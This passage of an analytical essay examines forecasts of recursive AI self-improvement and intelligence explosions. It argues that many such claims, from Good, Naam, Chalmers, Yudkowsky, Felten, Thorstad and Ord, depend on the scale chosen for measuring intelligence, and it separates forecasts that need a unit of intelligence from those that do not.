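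The difference between agents would be harder to notice in an ordinary market. These participants saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas a customer normally sees only one agent's deals. Customers who cannot tell that a better agent would save them 12% have little reason to pay more for it, so a company can sell an agent that bargains better than its rivals' agents without winning many of their customers.

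### Would automated research make leads last longer?

Companies already use AI in their own research. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, the company with the best models might also improve them fastest, so a small lead could grow. So far, though, leads have been short. According to Epoch AI, open models lagged behind the best models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and the lag had risen only to four months in early 2026.

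This reply is weaker than it seems, because a lag can stay the same in months while the gap in capability grows. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader's new models double the pace of its research. Four months later, the follower reaches the same point and its pace doubles too. By then the leader has made eight months of progress at the old pace. The follower stays four months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled.

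The lag itself would grow if followers could not get the same speed-up, for example because the leader kept its best model for its own researchers. Such a lead would show up late in published scores, because Epoch AI dates each model from its release.

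## Does a forecast of runaway AI progress need a unit of intelligence?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process *recursive self-improvement*, whether AI systems design their successors on their own or only help people to do it.

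Saying that each machine is better than the last only ranks them. Runaway progress also seems to require that the improvements don't shrink, and nobody has a unit of intelligence for comparing their sizes. People who argue about it have therefore either assumed such a unit, often without saying so, or measured something else.

### Naam's model

Gwern quotes a short calculation against an intelligence explosion from Naam's 2014 posts. Naam assumes that the work of designing a mind of intelligence n grows as n². An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then do twice the work, which is enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so Naam concludes that the process would not reach "escape velocity".

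The calculation assumes that a designer at level 1 can build only a level 1 machine, which contradicts its starting point, where a team at level 1 has built a machine at level 2. If the team's work was enough to reach level 2, the level 2 machine, doing twice as much work, can build one at level 2 × √2, or about 2.8, which is 1.4 times as intelligent as its designer. Gwern adds that an AI could always match its own intelligence by copying itself.

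Naam's second post has a better argument, which doesn't depend on this mistake. It defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and uses a reader's spreadsheet to follow successive generations of machines. In almost every case where difficulty rises faster than intelligence, progress levels off. If difficulty grows as n² and each design takes the same time, each machine is better than its designer, but their levels (1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on) approach 4 without ever reaching it.

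Gwern objects that this result comes from holding the budget fixed. The same curve also describes how the work needed for each doubling rises. In the table below, a unit of work is what the original team does in one period, and a designer at level n does n units per period.

| Design | Units of work | Periods for one designer | Designers needed to finish in one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 designs level 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
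| Level 2 designs level 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Level 4 designs level 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Level 8 designs level 16 | 64 | 8 | 8 |

If a single designer takes as long as it needs at each stage, the machines reach level 2 after one period, level 4 after three, level 8 after seven and level 16 after fifteen. The level rises by an average of one per period, without limit. If the machines can also run enough copies of themselves, and the copies work together perfectly, the level doubles every period. So the same n² difficulty can lead to a ceiling, steady growth or exponential growth, depending on how much time and how many copies are available. The exponential case is optimistic, because copies need hardware and large teams duplicate work. But Naam's models are biased toward slower growth, because they include hardware that the AI designs for itself but not the new hardware it could get as computers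 improve anyway.

Gwern also argues that a runaway process need not continue forever to matter, as long as it ends well above human level. In the example, the process ends at four times the team's research ability. Whether that would transform the world depends on what such a machine could do, which the model doesn't cover.

### One history on three scales

The claim that work grows as the square of intelligence makes sense only if "twice as intelligent" has a meaning. Naam's second post gives it one by defining intelligence as research ability. Without such a definition, the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

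Suppose AI systems do a job whose results are easy to check, and the number of jobs per failure doubles every year.

| Year | Jobs per failure | Doublings since the start | Jobs done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 93.75% |

All three columns describe the same systems, but jobs per failure grow exponentially, doublings grow linearly, and the percentage levels off. If A is the number of jobs per failure, the number of doublings is log₂ A and the share of jobs done correctly is 1 − 1/A. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a similar point by Marcus Hutter (2012) among the reasons to doubt predictions of a "singularity", a common name for runaway progress.

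The systems come in the same order on every scale, and the dates on which they pass outside tests are also the same. If the system from year 3 is the first to run a warehouse for a day without help, that happens in year 3 whichever scale we use. But whether the improvement in year 4 was larger or smaller than the one in year 3 depends on the scale.

Counting how often a new system takes first place doesn't measure the rate of progress either. Lewis imagines a company that has an outstanding model ready. If the company released it in one step, first place would change hands once. If it released a hundred versions, each slightly better than the last and ending with the same model, the count would be a hundred.

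### What believers and sceptics assume

The philosopher David Chalmers stated Good's argument more carefully in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). Its central premise is the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than people can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, then 25 such steps make the last machine about 11 times as intelligent as people. But "10% more intelligent" is meaningful only if intelligence is measured on a ratio scale.

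Chalmers also offered a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires some capacity G, such as programming skill, where increases in G bring proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. It also requires that the abilities people care about, such as doing science, tend to rise with G. This version is an improvement because programming skill may be easier to measure than intelligence, but it needs evidence that the other abilities keep rising as G does.

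In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads on average to k new ones. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky sorts opinions about AI in the same way, by whether they predict an "intelligence fizzle" (k below 1), a steady "combustion" (k slightly above 1) or an "explosion" (k far above 1).

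Physicists can count neutrons, but we have no similar way to count improvements in intelligence. In the table of jobs, let k be the ratio of each year's gain to the previous year's gain. Jobs per failure rise by 1, 2, 4 and 8, so k is 2. Doublings rise by 1 each year, so k is 1. The percentage rises by 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 points, so k is a half. The same history is therefore an explosion by the first measure, a borderline case by the second and a fizzle by the third.

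Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know k and says that he doesn't mean the comparison with neutrons as an argument. He proposes that each side write down how much improvement it expects from a given investment, so that historical evidence could prove the prediction wrong. His own case for an explosion, in a version he calls "incredibly oversimplified", uses human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution apparently did not need exponentially more effort for each gain. The times can be measured in years, but the argument also requires the two gains in ability to be similar in size, and there is no scale for comparing them.

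The chain reaction also shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes, which can be measured without a unit of intelligence. About 0.6% of the neutrons in the Chicago reactor came out late, and without them the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky calculates that if k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. The multiplication per round would have been the same, but each round would have taken far less time. Similarly, an AI that can improve itself by rewriting software could go through many more rounds of improvement in a year than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

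The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue that there might be no intelligence explosion, in a series for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy that includes *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). According to an earlier post in the series, the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the programs' methods improved exponentially. If designing machines is like this, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time T it has reached about T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

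Some readers replied that linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in playing strength. Felten agreed that the two scales make the same predictions but argued that Elo is the natural one, partly because chess officials divide players into classes 200 Elo points wide. Those classes are a good reason to use Elo for chess players, but they don't show which scale suits machines that design other machines.

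The choice of scale reverses Felten's conclusion. If intelligence on an Elo-like scale grows as T log T, then on the corresponding scale of strength it grows as T^T, which is faster than exponential. T^T is 10 billion when T is 10 and about 10^26 when T is 20. An exponential that starts at 1 when T is 0 and reaches 10 billion when T is 10 would reach only 10^20 when T is 20.

Felten's argument about perfect play is stronger because it holds on either scale. A program that makes mistakes in only half of its games scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, so no player can be more than about 200 Elo points better than it. In 2018, he thought the best programs were already close to this limit and would soon stop improving. There may be a similar limit to how well a machine can design other machines, but we can't infer from chess where it is.

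In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that its assumptions about growth are implausible. One of his reasons, much like Felten's, is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvements in tasks such as chess. The same reply applies, since whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it.

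Thorstad's other objections don't depend on a unit of intelligence. He cites evidence from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that good ideas become harder to find. By their estimate, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is a good reason to expect progress to slow if the number of researchers stays the same. But chips kept improving for decades because companies employed more researchers, and automated research could increase the workforce much faster. So the dispute is about whether research labour would grow faster than the difficulty of the research.

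Thorstad also raises bottlenecks as an objection. If a tenth of a model's development time is spent on something AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a factory, then development can never become more than ten times as fast, however intelligent the AI is. This would prevent unlimited acceleration but still allow a tenfold speedup.

Thorstad's argument is also limited to the claim that AI will become "orders of magnitude more intelligent", which assumes a ratio scale of intelligence. Someone could reject that claim and still believe that AI will soon outperform people at every kind of research.

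### Counting labour instead of intelligence

Recent models of self-improvement often measure efficiency instead of intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes a model that begins when AI can already do research as well as a person. In this model, A is the efficiency of the software, and doubling A doubles the number of equally good AI researchers that the same computers can run. Efficiency has a true zero, and "twice as efficient" has a clear meaning.

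The model borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth of A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The amount of research labour |
| δ | How productive each researcher is |
| λ | How well extra researchers add to the total; it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work |
| β | How quickly new ideas become harder to find |

When AI does all the research, L is the computing power C multiplied by A. If C stays fixed, the growth of A is proportional to A^r, where

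r = 1 + λ − β

Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and the doublings speed up, but if β is 0.8, r is 0.8 and they slow down. Harder ideas therefore prevent a runaway only if β is at least as large as λ. In principle, economists can estimate both numbers without measuring intelligence.

*the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, describes a similar loop. It measures software by how many operations using 2020's methods would equal one operation using current methods, and calls the two outcomes a "software singularity" and a "software fizzle".

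Ord calls such models a "labour explosion", because they describe a growing number of researchers who never become more intelligent. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on improving their own intelligence. But more labour may not help with every problem. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's methods succeed in fields where no program can check the quality of an answer.

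### What it would take to reach infinity

If r is above 1, the equation makes A infinite by a definite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called a *vertical asymptote*. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. The equation may still describe progress well until some limit takes effect.

Ord argues that even the mathematical possibility depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. He calls the length of one such round the *generation time* and proves that A has a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

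- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The improvements add up without limit.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every round takes at least a month, at most 48 rounds fit into four years, and A remains finite however large each improvement is. A also remains finite if the rounds shorten too slowly. For example, rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on would together take infinitely long.

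Ord thinks there is probably a minimum generation time, because training models and building chip factories take time. In that case, progress might accelerate as AI took over from human researchers, continue exponentially at the faster pace and eventually level off. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he says self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

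Some changes of scale preserve a vertical asymptote, and others remove it. If a measure A rises without limit as a certain date approaches, so does log A. But if the number of jobs per failure becomes infinite, the share of jobs done correctly only reaches 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon could become infinite in this way. The system would then be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, but might still be worse than people at learning or creative work.

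A measure can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm grows more slowly than exponentially. Suppose a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord calculates that if this pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. That is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote, and the measure's logarithm grows only as t². He concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote unless one already knows the form of the equation.

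### The speed of research

A forecaster can also estimate how much AI speeds up research. Suppose people alone would need twelve months to get from one AI system to a better one, and people with AI would need six. Progress is then twice as fast on every scale, because both times are for getting from the same first system to the same second one. Ord considers a tenfold speed-up of this kind, which would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year. He thinks it could be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its shape.

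Nobody observes the twelve months without AI, because the company used AI. Analysts therefore often compare recent progress with earlier progress. METR did so when it concluded that Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. But the improvements differ between the two periods, so comparing them requires a scale with equal steps.

Experiments could avoid this problem by randomly assigning research tasks to teams with and without AI and timing the work. But if half of a project's time is spent waiting for results and AI doubles the speed of the rest, the whole project becomes only 1.33 times as fast. A speed-up on single tasks can therefore greatly overstate the effect on research overall. Generation times are easier to record, and Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them.

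### Which forecasts survive without a unit?

| Forecast | What a test of it would need | Does it need a unit of intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI will prove a particular theorem by 2030 | A proof and a date | No |
| Each AI system will design a better one | An agreed ranking of the systems | No |
| AI will make research twice as fast | The time the same progress would take without AI | No |
| AI labour will double every six months | A count of equally good AI workers | No |
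| Progress will approach a vertical asymptote | A measure with no upper limit | No, but the choice of measure matters |
| Intelligence will grow exponentially | A scale on which "twice as intelligent" has a meaning | Yes |
| Each improvement in intelligence will be smaller than the last | A scale with equal steps | Yes |
| AI will be a thousand times as intelligent as people | A scale with a true zero | Yes |

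Sceptics of runaway AI progress need a unit of intelligence as often as believers do, because neither "returns to intelligence will diminish" nor "intelligence will explode" is well defined until the forecaster says what they are measuring.

A forecast that needs no unit may still be uninformative. In Naam's example, each machine designs a better one forever, yet none reaches level 4. Anyone who expects AI to far surpass people therefore has to name things it will do that people can't, preferably with dates. Lewis recommends settling questions about AI with specific evidence where possible. For example, the number of incidents and the price of insurance can help show whether AI makes cyberattacks more dangerous. He also points out that it is hard to know whether a score of 300 on the Epoch index matters, while a doubling of unemployment clearly would.
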